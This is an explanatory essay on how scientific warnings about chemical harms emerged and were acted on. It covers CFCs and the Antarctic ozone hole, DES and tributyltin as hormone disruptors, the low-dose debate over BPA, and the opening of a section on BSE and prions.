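### Which clues existed before 1974

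Chemists knew that chlorine reacts with ozone before CFCs were invented. In 1907 the German chemist Fritz Weigert showed in the laboratory that ozone breaks down faster in light when chlorine is present, and two British chemists re-examined the reaction in 1934. Sydney Chapman published the first theory of how sunlight makes ozone in 1930, the year of Midgley's candle demonstration.

But a chemist in 1930 had no reason to connect these facts. Nobody had measured CFCs in the open air or knew of a way for much chlorine to reach the stratosphere. Chapman's theory dealt only with oxygen and did not suggest that traces of other substances could upset the balance. Mégie thinks precaution was "quite impossible" at that time, because scientists did not fully identify the processes that control ozone until the end of the 1960s.

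The decisive clue came from a dispute about supersonic airliners, which the United States, Britain and France were developing to fly in the stratosphere. In 1970 the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen showed that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone in a catalytic cycle like the one above, with nitric oxide in place of chlorine. In 1971 Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, warned that the exhaust from a large fleet could seriously thin the ozone layer. According to Morris's *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, the US government paid for a research programme, which reported in 1974 that the effects might be serious.

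Mégie calls the aircraft threat scientifically unfounded. That seems too strong, since nitrogen oxides do destroy ozone. But Congress cancelled the American aircraft in 1971 and airlines flew only 14 Concordes, so the expected fleet never existed. Even if the warning was a false alarm, it taught chemists that traces of certain gases could destroy a great deal of ozone.

Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone came even closer. In 1973 they worked out the chlorine cycle while studying the exhaust of the planned Space Shuttle, whose booster rockets release hydrogen chloride. They did not mention CFCs, which were a far larger source of chlorine. For about forty years after 1930, nobody knew that CFCs could destroy ozone, and this ignorance was probably unavoidable. From about 1971, anyone who knew both Crutzen's chemistry and Lovelock's measurements could have made the connection, and somebody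 did about two years later.

### Ten years of argument

In December 1974 Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFCs in aerosols, and the next year American consumers began to boycott the sprays. Aerosols were an easy target because they made up nearly half of American CFC use and a pump or a different gas could often do the same job. Russell Peterson, chair of the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, argued that chemicals "are not innocent until proven guilty". He had spent 26 years as a chemist at DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer. In 1976 the US government decided to ban CFC aerosols, and the ban took effect in 1978. Canada and a few Nordic countries also restricted them.

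Manufacturers objected that the theory was untested and that nobody had measured any loss of ozone, both of which were true in 1975. But Mégie estimates that about ten years passed, on average, between the production of CFCs and the resulting ozone loss, because the gas stayed in refrigerators and foam before it leaked and then took years to rise. The ozone trends that scientists first detected in the mid-1980s reflected less than a quarter of what industry had emitted by then, so waiting to measure a loss meant that a much larger one would follow.

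Critics also pointed out that volcanoes and sea salt put far more chlorine into the air than CFCs do, but rain removes nearly all of that natural chlorine before it can reach the stratosphere.

A better argument for waiting was that forecasts of ozone loss kept changing as laboratories revised the reaction speeds. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual loss of around 16%. It lowered that to 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. Reason reports that by 1984 the academy thought total ozone might even rise by 1%. Meanwhile, CFC makers lost interest in substitutes. Mégie's reconstruction shows the world spending $500 million a year on developing them from 1974 to 1978, followed by a gap until 1986.

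### The hole over Antarctica

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone from the ground at Halley Bay since the 1950s. It used an instrument that compares two wavelengths of ultraviolet sunlight, one of which ozone absorbs more strongly. A reading of 100 Dobson units means that all the ozone overhead would form a layer one millimetre thick if brought to ground-level pressure and 0 °C.

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported in *Nature* that the October ozone average at Halley Bay had fallen from about 300 units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. Reason gives the loss as 50%, which fits later years better than 1984. By either figure, much of the ozone there was disappearing every spring, while forecasts at the time were for a global loss of a few per cent over several decades. Farman's team had hesitated to publish because their instrument was old and they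 assumed that American satellites would have detected so large a fall. They first replaced the instrument and checked the result against another station.

NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite, which had mapped ozone since 1978, had also recorded the loss, but its software marked readings below 180 units as suspect because nobody had ever recorded such low values. NASA kept these readings, contrary to a popular story that its computers threw them away, and in 1984 its scientists noticed that the suspect readings clustered over Antarctica. They compared them with data from the ground station at the South Pole, which was reporting a normal 300 units because of a measurement error, so they were still checking when Farman's paper appeared. When they re-examined the satellite data, they found that the loss covered an area the size of the continent. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had also presented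 unusually low readings from another Antarctic station in 1984, but few people took notice.

### Why the theory had missed it

The cycle Molina and Rowland described needs single oxygen atoms, which are plentiful at about 40 kilometres, and they expected most of the damage there. The Antarctic loss occurred at roughly 12 to 24 kilometres in early spring, when the sun is low and single oxygen atoms are rare. At that height, most of the chlorine should also have been bound in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate.

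Farman and his colleagues suspected chlorine, but others proposed that changing winds were bringing up air with little ozone, or that the sun's activity had produced extra nitrogen oxides. In 1986 Susan Solomon and three co-authors, including Rowland, suggested that the missing step happened on clouds.

During the polar winter, strong winds circle Antarctica and cut its air off from the warmer air to the north. The stratosphere inside becomes so cold that thin clouds form even in its very dry air. On the surface of the cloud particles, the two harmless chlorine compounds react with each other:

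HCl + ClONO2 → Cl2 + HNO3

The nitric acid (HNO3) stays in the cloud particles, so its nitrogen can't recapture the chlorine. When the sun returns, it splits the chlorine gas (Cl2) into atoms, which destroy ozone. A second cycle, which Luisa and Mario Molina worked out in 1987, lets the chlorine keep destroying ozone without single oxygen atoms. Two ClO molecules join, and sunlight breaks the pair into two chlorine atoms and an oxygen molecule. The loss continues until late spring, when the ring of winds breaks up and ozone-rich air flows in.

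Molina and Rowland had considered only reactions between gases, so their theory could not have predicted the hole. Mégie describes the hole as a threshold effect. Polar ozone losses became large once stratospheric chlorine passed about 2 parts per billion, around 1980. Below that level the cloud reactions hardly mattered, so measurements from the 1960s could not have revealed them. Shanklin later wrote that the most startling lesson was how quickly the planet can change (quoted in Black 2010, a BBC blog post).

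### The Montreal Protocol

In March 1985, two months before the news from Halley Bay, governments had signed the Vienna Convention, which recognised that changes to the ozone layer could be harmful but did not limit any chemicals. On 16 September 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and to freeze their use of halons, the bromine compounds in some fire extinguishers.

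The cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute when countries signed the Montreal Protocol. In 1986, scientists at McMurdo Station in Antarctica had concluded only that chlorine chemistry "probably plays an important role". In August and September 1987, a NASA research plane flew into the hole and found that ozone dropped sharply just where chlorine monoxide (ClO) rose, but NASA announced this at the end of September, after the signing.

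| Harm from CFCs | Wide use | First stated | Good evidence | Effective action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of ozone worldwide | late 1940s | 1974 | 1988 | 1987 |
| Antarctic ozone hole | late 1940s | 1985 | 1985 for the loss, 1987 for its cause | 1987 |

Governments acted on the worldwide loss of ozone before the evidence was good, which they had not done for asbestos, DDT or PCBs. DuPont had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they were harmful. In March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Later that month an international panel confirmed that ozone had fallen over the northern hemisphere. Less than three weeks after Heckert's letter, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

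The 1987 cuts were too small. Mégie calculates that the stratosphere could absorb about a fifth of mid-1980s emissions without passing 2 parts per billion, so halving emissions would only have slowed the rise. Governments agreed on a full phase-out in 1990 and brought it forward in 1992.

### Earlier action and good luck

Mégie also estimated the effects of an earlier phase-out, in which the world halves production in 1978 and again about a decade later. In this scenario, chlorine levels off at 1.9 parts per billion in the early 1990s, and the ozone hole never develops. The real phase-out cost about $256 billion in his model, and the earlier one would have cost 13% more, or 3% more if savings in the distant future count for more.

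The difference between 1.9 and 2 is very small for a model of the whole atmosphere, and nobody in 1978 could have aimed for a threshold that was still unknown. But the scenario doesn't depend on anyone having foreseen the ozone hole, because the worldwide ozone loss that Molina and Rowland had predicted was reason enough for the first cut.

In 2009 Paul Newman and his colleagues at NASA modelled what would have happened without any controls if emissions had kept growing by 3% a year. In the model, two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065, with losses everywhere and not just at the poles. They assumed that governments would not react as the ozone disappeared, so the result is better read as a measure of what CFCs could do than as a forecast.

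Crutzen argued in his 1995 Nobel lecture that if the chemical industry had built its products on bromine instead of chlorine, a severe ozone hole would have appeared worldwide and in every season in the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to find the cause. Atom for atom, bromine destroys ozone almost a hundred times as effectively as chlorine, because sunlight quickly breaks up the compounds that capture bromine. Midgley's team had chosen chlorine and fluorine for reasons unrelated to ozone. Farman (1990), in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, likewise credited good fortune rather than good judgement, though he also thought society had been moving too fast to notice the signs.

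### The ozone layer in 2026

The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the protocol, said in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5% of the substances the protocol was meant to remove. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly, because CFCs already in the air last for decades or longer. Since about 2000, the amount of ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

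The WMO and the UN Environment Programme review the science every four years. In their 2022 assessment, they expected ozone to return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's web page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

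The size of the ozone hole depends heavily on the weather, so single years are a poor guide to the trend. In 2025 the missing ozone reached at most 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010 (WMO, 2026). In 2026 unusually strong polar winds produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of records, averaging 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. Newman estimates that it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels (quoted in NOAA, 2026).

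Factories are still allowed to use ozone-destroying chemicals as raw materials for other products, and some of these chemicals escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that these leaks, together with space debris, could postpone full recovery by up to a decade. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the network that monitors ozone is also shrinking. A setback could therefore go unnoticed. In November 2026 governments discussed new stations, mainly in the Global South, to track the controlled chemicals, but could not agree on how to run them.

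### Substitutes with harms of their own

Industry first replaced many CFCs with HCFCs, which contain hydrogen and so mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere. HCFCs still carry some chlorine there, and the Montreal Protocol is phasing them out too. Their successors, HFCs, contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone the way CFCs do, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

This harm was foreseeable. Veerabhadran Ramanathan had shown in 1975 that CFCs trap heat, and HFCs do too, because the carbon–fluorine bonds in both absorb heat radiation that would otherwise escape to space. Replacing CFCs with HFCs still helped the ozone layer, and even the climate, since most CFCs trap more heat. But by 2016 HFC use was growing by 10 to 15% a year. That October, governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment, which requires cuts of 80 to 85% by dates between 2036 and 2047. The Ozone Secretariat's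 *Kigali Amendment* (2026) estimates that this will avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100, and reports that world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023.

The air still contains more HFC-23 than countries' reported emissions can explain. This very strong greenhouse gas is mainly a by-product of making an HCFC, and in November 2026 governments asked for more research into the gap. The newest refrigerants, HFOs, break down within days and warm the climate very little, but one common in car air conditioning breaks down into trifluoroacetic acid, which rain carries into rivers and groundwater, where it hardly degrades. Other manufacturers have returned to older substances such as isobutane, which many household refrigerators now use. Isobutane is flammable, but each refrigerator holds so little that the risk of fire is small.

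## DES and tributyltin, 1938–1991: harm through hormones

DES, a synthetic oestrogen, and tributyltin (TBT), an ingredient of ship paint, interfered with hormones, the chemical signals that direct how a body grows and reproduces. DES left women infertile, and TBT caused female sea snails to grow penises. Nobody testing CFCs in 1930 would have thought of the stratosphere, whereas toxicologists were used to looking for harm inside living bodies. But they mostly looked for illness and death soon after exposure.

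### How toxicologists set a safe dose

Toxicologists usually assume a standard dose-response relation, in which harm grows with the dose and vanishes below a threshold. On a graph of the share of animals harmed against the dose, the line stays at zero up to the threshold, because the body can break down a little of the substance or repair the damage. Above the threshold the line climbs, then levels off once nearly every animal is ill.

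A laboratory gives groups of animals different doses of a chemical and finds the highest one that causes no visible harm. To set a limit for people, regulators then typically divide that dose by 100, allowing a factor of ten in case people are more sensitive than the animals and another ten because some people are more sensitive than others. If rats tolerate 5 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.05 mg per kilogram a day. For cancer-causing substances that damage DNA, regulators generally assume that any dose carries some risk.

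The safety factor also gives some protection when a small group of animals happens to show no harm. But no factor helps if the laboratory measures the wrong thing or ends the study too early. The method also relies on the assumption that a dose below the lowest one tested can only be safer.

### A drug that did not prevent miscarriage

Charles Dodds and his colleagues first made DES in 1938. It was about five times as potent as the strongest natural oestrogen, cheap to make and free of patents, and companies sold it under more than 200 brand names. Doctors at the time believed that a fall in oestrogen caused miscarriages, and American doctors prescribed DES in pregnancy from 1947. According to Ibarreta and Swan's *The DES story*, the fall is a consequence of a failing pregnancy, so giving more oestrogen could not save it. The early trials that seemed to show a benefit had no comparison group.

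In 1953 William Dieckmann and his colleagues in Chicago published a controlled trial in which about 1,600 pregnant women took either DES or a placebo. DES did not reduce miscarriages or later complications, and a smaller trial reached the same conclusion. When two researchers reanalysed Dieckmann's published figures in 1978, using methods already available in 1953, they found that DES had increased the problems it was supposed to prevent.

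Use of DES fell after the trials but did not stop. One advertisement recommended the drug for "routine prophylaxis in all pregnancies", including for women who had never had a miscarriage. In 1952, two doctors who had found DES useless wrote that magazine articles had made it so popular that only "a courageous physician" could refuse it.

### Eight patients in Boston

In 1970 Arthur Herbst and Robert Scully reported seven cases of a vaginal cancer, clear-cell adenocarcinoma, in young women at Massachusetts General Hospital. Doctors knew the tumour in older women, but "none of us had heard of it in young people", Herbst recalled in UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga*. By the following year there was an eighth patient, and all eight were between 15 and 22.

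Herbst's team compared each of the eight patients with four other young women and asked about the mothers' pregnancies. Seven of the patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the 32 controls' mothers had. The study was tiny, but chance would very rarely produce this result. In seven of the groups of five, exactly one mother had taken the drug. If DES were unrelated to the cancer, the chance that she would be the patient's mother all seven times would be one in 5⁷, or about one in 78,000. A second study confirmed the link within months.

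Ibarreta and Swan call the discovery a fortunate accident. The hospital had given DES to unusually many women because it had hosted early research on the drug. If the same patients had gone to several hospitals, each might have seen one unusual tumour and not investigated further. The cancer affects fewer than one in 1,000 exposed daughters, and a registry that Herbst set up in 1972 had recorded fewer than 800 cases worldwide by the time of the agency's report.

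Doctors discovered the more common injuries only because they had begun examining the daughters for cancer. *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* (Hoover, Hyer and colleagues, 2011) combined three long-running studies of 4,653 exposed and 1,927 unexposed women. The table shows the share who had each problem by age 45, or by 55 for the last three rows. The pregnancy figures include only women who had been pregnant, except those for premature birth and stillbirth, which include only women who had given birth.

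| Problem | Exposed to DES in the womb | Not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Infertility | 33.3% | 15.5% |
| Premature birth | 53.3% | 17.8% |
| Loss of a pregnancy in the middle three months | 16.4% | 1.7% |
| Pregnancy outside the womb | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| Stillbirth | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| Menopause before 45 | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| Breast cancer at 40 or older | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Clear-cell cancer | 0.1% | no cases |

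The clear-cell cancer figure is based on four cases, compared with the 0.1 expected from national rates. Infertility affected hundreds of times as many women, but a doctor who saw an infertile 30-year-old had no reason to ask what drugs her mother had taken during pregnancy.

Most of these women reported their own pregnancies, and those who knew they had been exposed may have remembered problems better. But results were similar in all three studies for every problem except one, and one of the studies followed the children from Dieckmann's trial. Risks were also higher among women with abnormal tissue in the vagina, a sign that their mothers had taken DES early and in large amounts. So more DES did more harm, as the standard curve would predict. The harm was so hard to recognise because it appeared some twenty years later, in the daughters of the women who had taken the drug.

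### The missing benefit and the second generation

The European Environment Agency's own chapter on DES contains evidence against the agency's 2001 statement that the drug's effects on the next generation came as a complete surprise. From 1938, researchers reported that DES caused cancer in laboratory animals, and in 1939 others found that oestrogens could harm animals during development. In 1945 a doctor promoting DES noted darkened skin around the nipples of newborn babies, which showed that the hormone had reached them in the womb. In 1948 Bernard Laplan, a doctor who believed the drug worked, warned of possible "latent effects on the reproductive and endocrine system of the infant". He would not give it to women with a family history of cancer.

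Laplan's warning came only a year after the drug's approval and was specific enough to count as a first statement of the reproductive damage. After that, doctors were uncertain about this harm rather than ignorant of it. But nobody seems to have suggested the vaginal cancer before the Boston cases. Looking back in 1965, Dodds noted that nobody had run long-term tests and was thankful that DES had turned out to be "such a non-toxic substance".

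Doctors could have stopped prescribing DES in pregnancy without foreseeing the cancer it caused. From 1953 there was good evidence that the drug did not help pregnant women, and a useless drug is not worth even a small and unknown risk. Stopping then would have spared the children exposed over the next 18 years. Ibarreta and Swan therefore blame a massive failure of the system more than a gap in science.

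In the United States, the FDA advised against DES in pregnancy in November 1971, seven months after the Boston study appeared. The Dutch health ministry followed in 1974 and the French authorities in 1977. But doctors in Mexico, Uganda and Poland were still prescribing it to pregnant women in the early 1990s. Estimates of the number of people exposed in the womb range from 2 to 10 million.

### Snails near the harbour

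Ships need protection against barnacles and weed. Price and Readman, in *Booster biocide antifoulants*, cite an estimate that a one-millimetre layer of slime slows a ship by 15%. TBT paints worked better than the earlier copper paints, and many owners of ships and yachts switched to them in the 1970s. The newer versions wore away slowly and released the poison at a steady rate for years.

Early research on TBT's toxicity focused on whether it killed organisms in the short term. Santillo, Johnston and Langston report in *Tributyltin (TBT) antifoulants* that these tests led people to expect effects only at concentrations of micrograms per litre. In 1985 the British government set a target of 20 nanograms per litre (ng/l) for coastal water. The target looked cautious by the usual method because it was at least fifty times lower than the levels thought to be harmful (a microgram is 1,000 nanograms).

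But in 1970 Stephen Blaber had already described female dog whelks with penises in Plymouth Sound, and had found more of them near the harbour than further away. Dog whelks are snails that live on rocky shores. The next year an American biologist, B. S. Smith, found the same thing in mud snails near harbours on the US east coast and named it imposex. Neither knew the cause, and chemists could not yet measure the small amounts of TBT in seawater.

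A female snail with imposex keeps her own organs and also grows male ones. OSPAR, the body through which European governments protect the north-east Atlantic, describes six stages of this change in *Status and Trends in the Levels of Imposex in Marine Gastropods*. A sperm duct and a small penis appear first, and the duct lengthens until it connects to the penis. The snail can still breed until tissue from the duct grows over the opening through which she lays her eggs. In the last stage, the egg capsules she cannot release form a solid mass inside her.

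### Finding the cause

Smith suspected TBT by 1981 but saw no sign that imposex stopped mud snails from breeding. Dog whelks were worse off. For *The Decline of the Gastropod Nucella lapillus Around South-West England*, Bryan, Gibbs and colleagues (1986) collected several thousand from more than 80 sites. They cubed the average penis length of each sex to compare volumes, and expressed the female figure as a percentage of the male one, so a female penis half as long as the male's scores 12.5%.

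Every population had some imposex. Scores were below 2% at some sites on the north coast, where harbours are few and Atlantic waves flush the shore, but scores above 50% were common near the big southern harbours. The problem was also recent. On the shore below the researchers' laboratory in Plymouth, the score had risen from under 5% in 1969–70 to 67% in 1985. Four preserved females from a 1935–36 experiment in Plymouth Sound had no penises.

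Sewage or some other harbour pollutant could have explained this pattern, so Bryan and colleagues analysed the snails' tissues. The degree of imposex rose with tin but was unrelated to arsenic, cadmium, copper, lead, silver or zinc. Imposex also increased markedly in snails they moved from a clean shore to a site near a Plymouth marina. They then kept 180 snails for 120 days in a tank with a rod coated in TBT paint, and used a second tank for comparison. Imposex developed readily at 20 ng/l of tin.

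From these results they judged that imposex could begin at about 1 ng/l of tin, or roughly 2.5 ng/l of TBT. One nanogram per litre is a gram in a million tonnes of water. This was an extrapolation, because they had not tested concentrations that low in the tank experiment. But in 1988 two of them and a colleague found that 3–5 ng/l of TBT was enough to sterilise female dog whelks. Britain's "safe" level was at least four times that, and water in marinas often contained more than 100 ng/l in summer.

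In the worst-affected places, Bryan and colleagues found few young snails and hardly any egg capsules. The adults were failing to replace themselves, although they were dying no faster than before. A test that counts dead adults after a few days cannot detect this kind of decline.

### What TBT does to a snail

Hormones work by binding to receptors, proteins that switch genes on or off. *Retinoid-X receptor action and disruption in development* (Mengeling and Furlow, 2026) reviews one such receptor, the retinoid X receptor (RXR), which occurs in most groups of animals. RXR usually attaches to DNA together with a partner receptor. Without a signal molecule, the pair represses certain genes. When the right molecule binds, the receptor changes shape, releases the proteins blocking the genes and attracts others that activate them. One such molecule is 9-cis retinoic acid, a relative of vitamin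 A.

In 2004 Jun-ichi Nishikawa and colleagues in Japan showed that TBT binds to the RXR of a rock snail, and that injecting females with 9-cis retinoic acid made them grow penises. The injections were strong evidence that imposex can arise through the receptor, because they caused it without any TBT. *RXR Expression in Marine Gastropods with Different Sensitivity to Imposex Development* recounts earlier explanations, in which TBT raised the level of male hormones or of a signalling molecule in the snail's nerves. Coastal Wiki's *TBT and Imposex* (2026) calls RXR a likely mechanism but says the details are not fully resolved.

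### The bans and Evans's objection

France banned TBT paint on boats under 25 metres in 1982, after oyster beds failed at Arcachon. Britain did the same in May 1987 and cut its target for TBT in seawater to 2 ng/l two years later. Other countries followed, but large ships could keep using TBT, on the theory that the open sea would dilute it. Governments agreed on a worldwide ban in 2001, and it took effect in 2008. If we count Smith's suspicion in 1981 as the first statement of the cause, the cause went unrecognized for about ten years of heavy use. Britain acted on small boats within a year of Bryan's study, but the delay for large ships was more than twenty years.

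In *Tributyltin Pollution: the catastrophe that never happened*, the marine biologist Evans (1999) called the worldwide ban premature. He argued that TBT brought enormous economic and environmental benefits, that the rules for small boats had already reduced contamination, that snail populations were recovering, and that serious pollution remained mostly near commercial ports. He wanted to wait until substitutes had proved at least as good overall. Evans, Birchenough and Brancato (2000) accepted that a ban was desirable but still wanted to delay it, because the replacements might be worse.

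Santillo and colleagues replied that recovery was patchy. Ten years after the French ban, parts of Arcachon Bay still held enough TBT to cause imposex, and by one estimate, 68 tonnes a year reached the North Sea from shipping. They also thought that asking whether other poisons were as bad as TBT was the wrong question, because non-stick coatings might need no poison at all.

Later monitoring mostly supports them on ships. Langston, Pope and colleagues, in *Recovery from TBT pollution in English Channel environments*, monitored clams in Southampton Water from the 1980s to 2009. In rivers with many yachts, TBT in the water fell quickly after 1987. Beside the commercial docks it rose at first, and clams were absent for much of the 1980s and 1990s. By 2009, a year after the ban on TBT on ships, a substantial population was living there. Dog whelks had vanished from Plymouth Hoe by 1985, but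 by 2013 they were back, with as wide a range of sizes as in 1967.

Evans was right that the snails could recover, and right to worry about substitutes. Price and Readman report that Irgarol 1051, a weedkiller that manufacturers added to copper paints, reached 1,700 ng/l on the French Riviera. At 60 ng/l it interferes with photosynthesis in the algae that corals depend on. But his phrase "never happened" does not fit the disappearance of snails from whole stretches of coast, and earlier bans caused part of the improvement he pointed to.

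OSPAR reports that imposex exceeded its safe limit at 81% of monitored sites in 2008 and 21% in 2020. Many of those sites are in or near harbours, so the wider coast is probably less affected. Old TBT persists in harbour mud. From rates measured in the late 1980s, Langston and colleagues estimated that the slowest site would take 33 years to lose half its TBT. Some countries still use TBT paints.

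### Wingspread, 1991

Until 1991 researchers studied these cases separately. Doctors studied DES daughters, marine biologists studied snails, and other scientists studied birds and seals with DDT and PCBs in their fat. Theo Colborn, an American zoologist, had noticed that animals around the Great Lakes often survived pollution but had young that developed badly. In July 1991 she brought 21 scientists from many disciplines to Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin.

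In a joint statement, they said they were certain that many man-made chemicals in the environment could disrupt the hormone systems of animals, including people. They listed DDT, some PCBs and TBT among the chemicals known to do so. They used DES to link the wildlife findings to humans, pointing out that people exposed to it in the womb had injuries resembling those in contaminated wildlife. Limn's *Sentinel Devices* likewise traces the declaration to studies of DES and observations of wildlife. The chemicals came to be called endocrine disruptors, after the endocrine glands, which make hormones.

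With the term "endocrine disruptor" to guide them, researchers could test whether a chemical binds to a hormone receptor and then examine the offspring of exposed animals, instead of waiting for a particular illness. But DES is a powerful hormone by design, and pregnant women took it in doses far higher than anyone gets from pollution. Most suspected endocrine disruptors bind to receptors thousands of times more weakly than DES does, which limits the analogy.

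### Can a smaller dose do more harm?

After Wingspread, some researchers went further and argued that the standard dose-response curve is often wrong for hormones. Their first claim was that endocrine disruptors do harm at doses below those regulators regard as safe. TBT showed that this can happen, although the snails followed an ordinary curve, with more TBT causing more imposex. Their second, bolder claim was that the curve can be non-monotonic, meaning that it changes direction, so that a small dose has an effect that a large one does not.

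It is easy to see how this could happen. Suppose that a chemical makes cells multiply by occupying their hormone receptors, and that at much higher doses it also kills them. If half the receptors are occupied at a dose of 1 and half the cells die at a dose of 100, a simple model of the net effect at dose *D* is

effect = *D* ÷ (*D* + 1) × 100 ÷ (*D* + 100)

| Dose | Receptors occupied | Cells surviving | Net effect |
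|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 100% | 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 91% | 83% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 1% |

A laboratory that tested only the two highest doses would see a hormonal effect of 9% at most and would miss the 83% effect at a dose of 10. Breast cancer cells in a dish respond to oestrogen in much the same way.

Results from whole animals are harder to interpret. In 1997 Frederick vom Saal and his colleagues at the University of Missouri reported that small doses of DES given to pregnant mice enlarged the prostates of their male offspring, while a large dose shrank them. The same group found enlarged prostates after low doses of bisphenol A (BPA), a weak oestrogen used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans. Two larger industry-funded studies did not reproduce the BPA result. Vom Saal objected that DES had no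 effect in those studies either, so the mice were probably unable to show an effect.

In a 2012 review, Laura Vandenberg and eleven colleagues, including Colborn and vom Saal, collected hundreds of examples of non-monotonic curves and concluded that they are common for hormones. They also argued that a threshold makes little sense when the body's own oestrogen is already acting, since any extra adds to it. Critics answer that the body adjusts its hormone levels and can absorb small disturbances. They add that most of the convincing examples come from cells in dishes or from small changes in tissue, and few from outcomes such as tumours or infertility in whole animals.

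### CLARITY-BPA

US government agencies tried to settle the argument over BPA with a joint project, CLARITY-BPA, which began in 2012. An FDA laboratory gave rats one of five daily doses, from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram, starting before birth. It ran a conventional safety study on some of the rats and sent animals and tissues to university researchers, who looked for subtler changes without knowing which dose each animal had received.

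In 2018 the FDA's scientists reported that BPA had minimal effects. They found more breast cancers in one set of females at the lowest dose, but not at higher doses, and doubted that BPA was the cause. By contrast, several of the university researchers reported many effects at the lowest dose in a joint analysis in 2020, often with non-monotonic dose-response curves.

So the project changed neither side's view, partly for a statistical reason. Anyone who makes 100 comparisons at the usual standard of significance should expect about five false alarms. People who believe in the standard curve can take an effect at the lowest dose alone for one of these, while people who expect non-monotonic curves see it as what BPA should do. Only a repeat study with the expected effect and dose specified in advance could show which it was. Some critics also thought the rat strain too insensitive to oestrogen,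 which would make the absence of an effect less reassuring.

### The European limit for BPA

In April 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut its tolerable daily intake of BPA from 4 micrograms to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, a 20,000-fold reduction. It relied on a study in which mice exposed before birth had more of a type of immune cell involved in inflammation and allergy. EFSA calculated an equivalent human dose of 8.2 nanograms per kilogram a day and divided it by 50, which gives 0.16, or 0.2 after rounding. It estimated that average diets in every age group exceeded the new limit at least a hundredfold.

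EFSA still used the traditional method of finding a dose and dividing it by a safety factor, which did not depend on a non-monotonic curve. The European Medicines Agency and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment disagreed with EFSA about what counts as harm. They objected that nobody had shown that a rise in these cells makes an animal or a person ill. The German institute proposed a limit of 200 nanograms, a thousand times higher than EFSA's. EFSA's limit is more cautious, but the objection is serious because a limit based on an early change in cells protects people only if that change leads to disease.

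The European Union acted on EFSA's opinion by banning BPA in materials that touch food. The ban took effect in January 2025, with transition periods until July 2026 for most products and January 2028 for some food cans. Since May 2025, the EU has also required companies that sell new substances to label them as endocrine disruptors where the evidence supports it. The FDA had not followed by 2025 and still considered BPA safe at the levels found in food.

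## BSE, 1986–1996: an infection that accepted biology had ruled out

BSE, or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that British cattle caught from feed containing the remains of other animals. Most biologists of the early 1980s thought the kind of agent that causes it could not exist, whereas DES and TBT did kinds of harm that toxicologists were not measuring. A government laboratory identified the disease in November 1986, and for most of the next ten years ministers told the public that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996 they announced that ten people, all under 42, had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare and fatal human brain disease, and had probably caught it from cattle.

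### A protein that spreads its own shape

BSE belongs to a family of diseases that leave the brain full of tiny holes, like a sponge. The family includes scrapie in sheep, CJD, and kuru, which the Fore people of Papua New Guinea caught by eating dead relatives at funerals.

All of these diseases involve PrP, a protein that healthy animals make and that is found mostly on the surface of nerve cells. A protein is a long chain that has to fold into a shape before it can work. The PrP chain can also fold in a second way, into flat sheets that stack. When a misfolded molecule touches a normal one, the normal one refolds to match it, and both can then convert others. The stacks grow into fibres, the fibres break, and each piece keeps growing from its ends. Nerve cells die as the fibres accumulate. Such an infectious protein is called a prion. It has no genes and doesn't need them, because the infected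 animal makes all the new protein.

Prions multiply slowly but steadily. If the amount of misfolded protein doubles every two months, it grows a billionfold in five years, and for most of that time the animal seems well. Because the protein is the body's own, the immune system does not react to it, so vets had no antibodies to test for in a living cow's blood. Heat kills bacteria and viruses by unravelling their proteins and damaging their genes, but misfolded PrP is packed too tightly to unravel easily and has no genes to damage.

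### How biologists received the idea

Every infectious agent that biologists understood, from bacteria to the smallest virus, copied itself using DNA or RNA. Under the rule that Francis Crick called the central dogma, genes determine the sequence of a protein, and a protein cannot pass its sequence on to another protein. Scrapie was hard to reconcile with this account. In 1967 Tikvah Alper and her colleagues in London reported that scrapie remained infectious after exposure to the wavelength of ultraviolet light most damaging to genes. The same year, the mathematician J. S. Griffith suggested how a protein might replicate without genes. In 1970 Crick mentioned scrapie as a reason not to be too certain of his rule.

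Stanley Prusiner, a neurologist in San Francisco, purified the scrapie agent from hamster brains. Treatments that destroy proteins made it less infectious, but treatments that destroy DNA and RNA did not. In 1982 he proposed that the agent was a protein and named it a prion, though he did not rule out a small piece of genetic material hidden inside.

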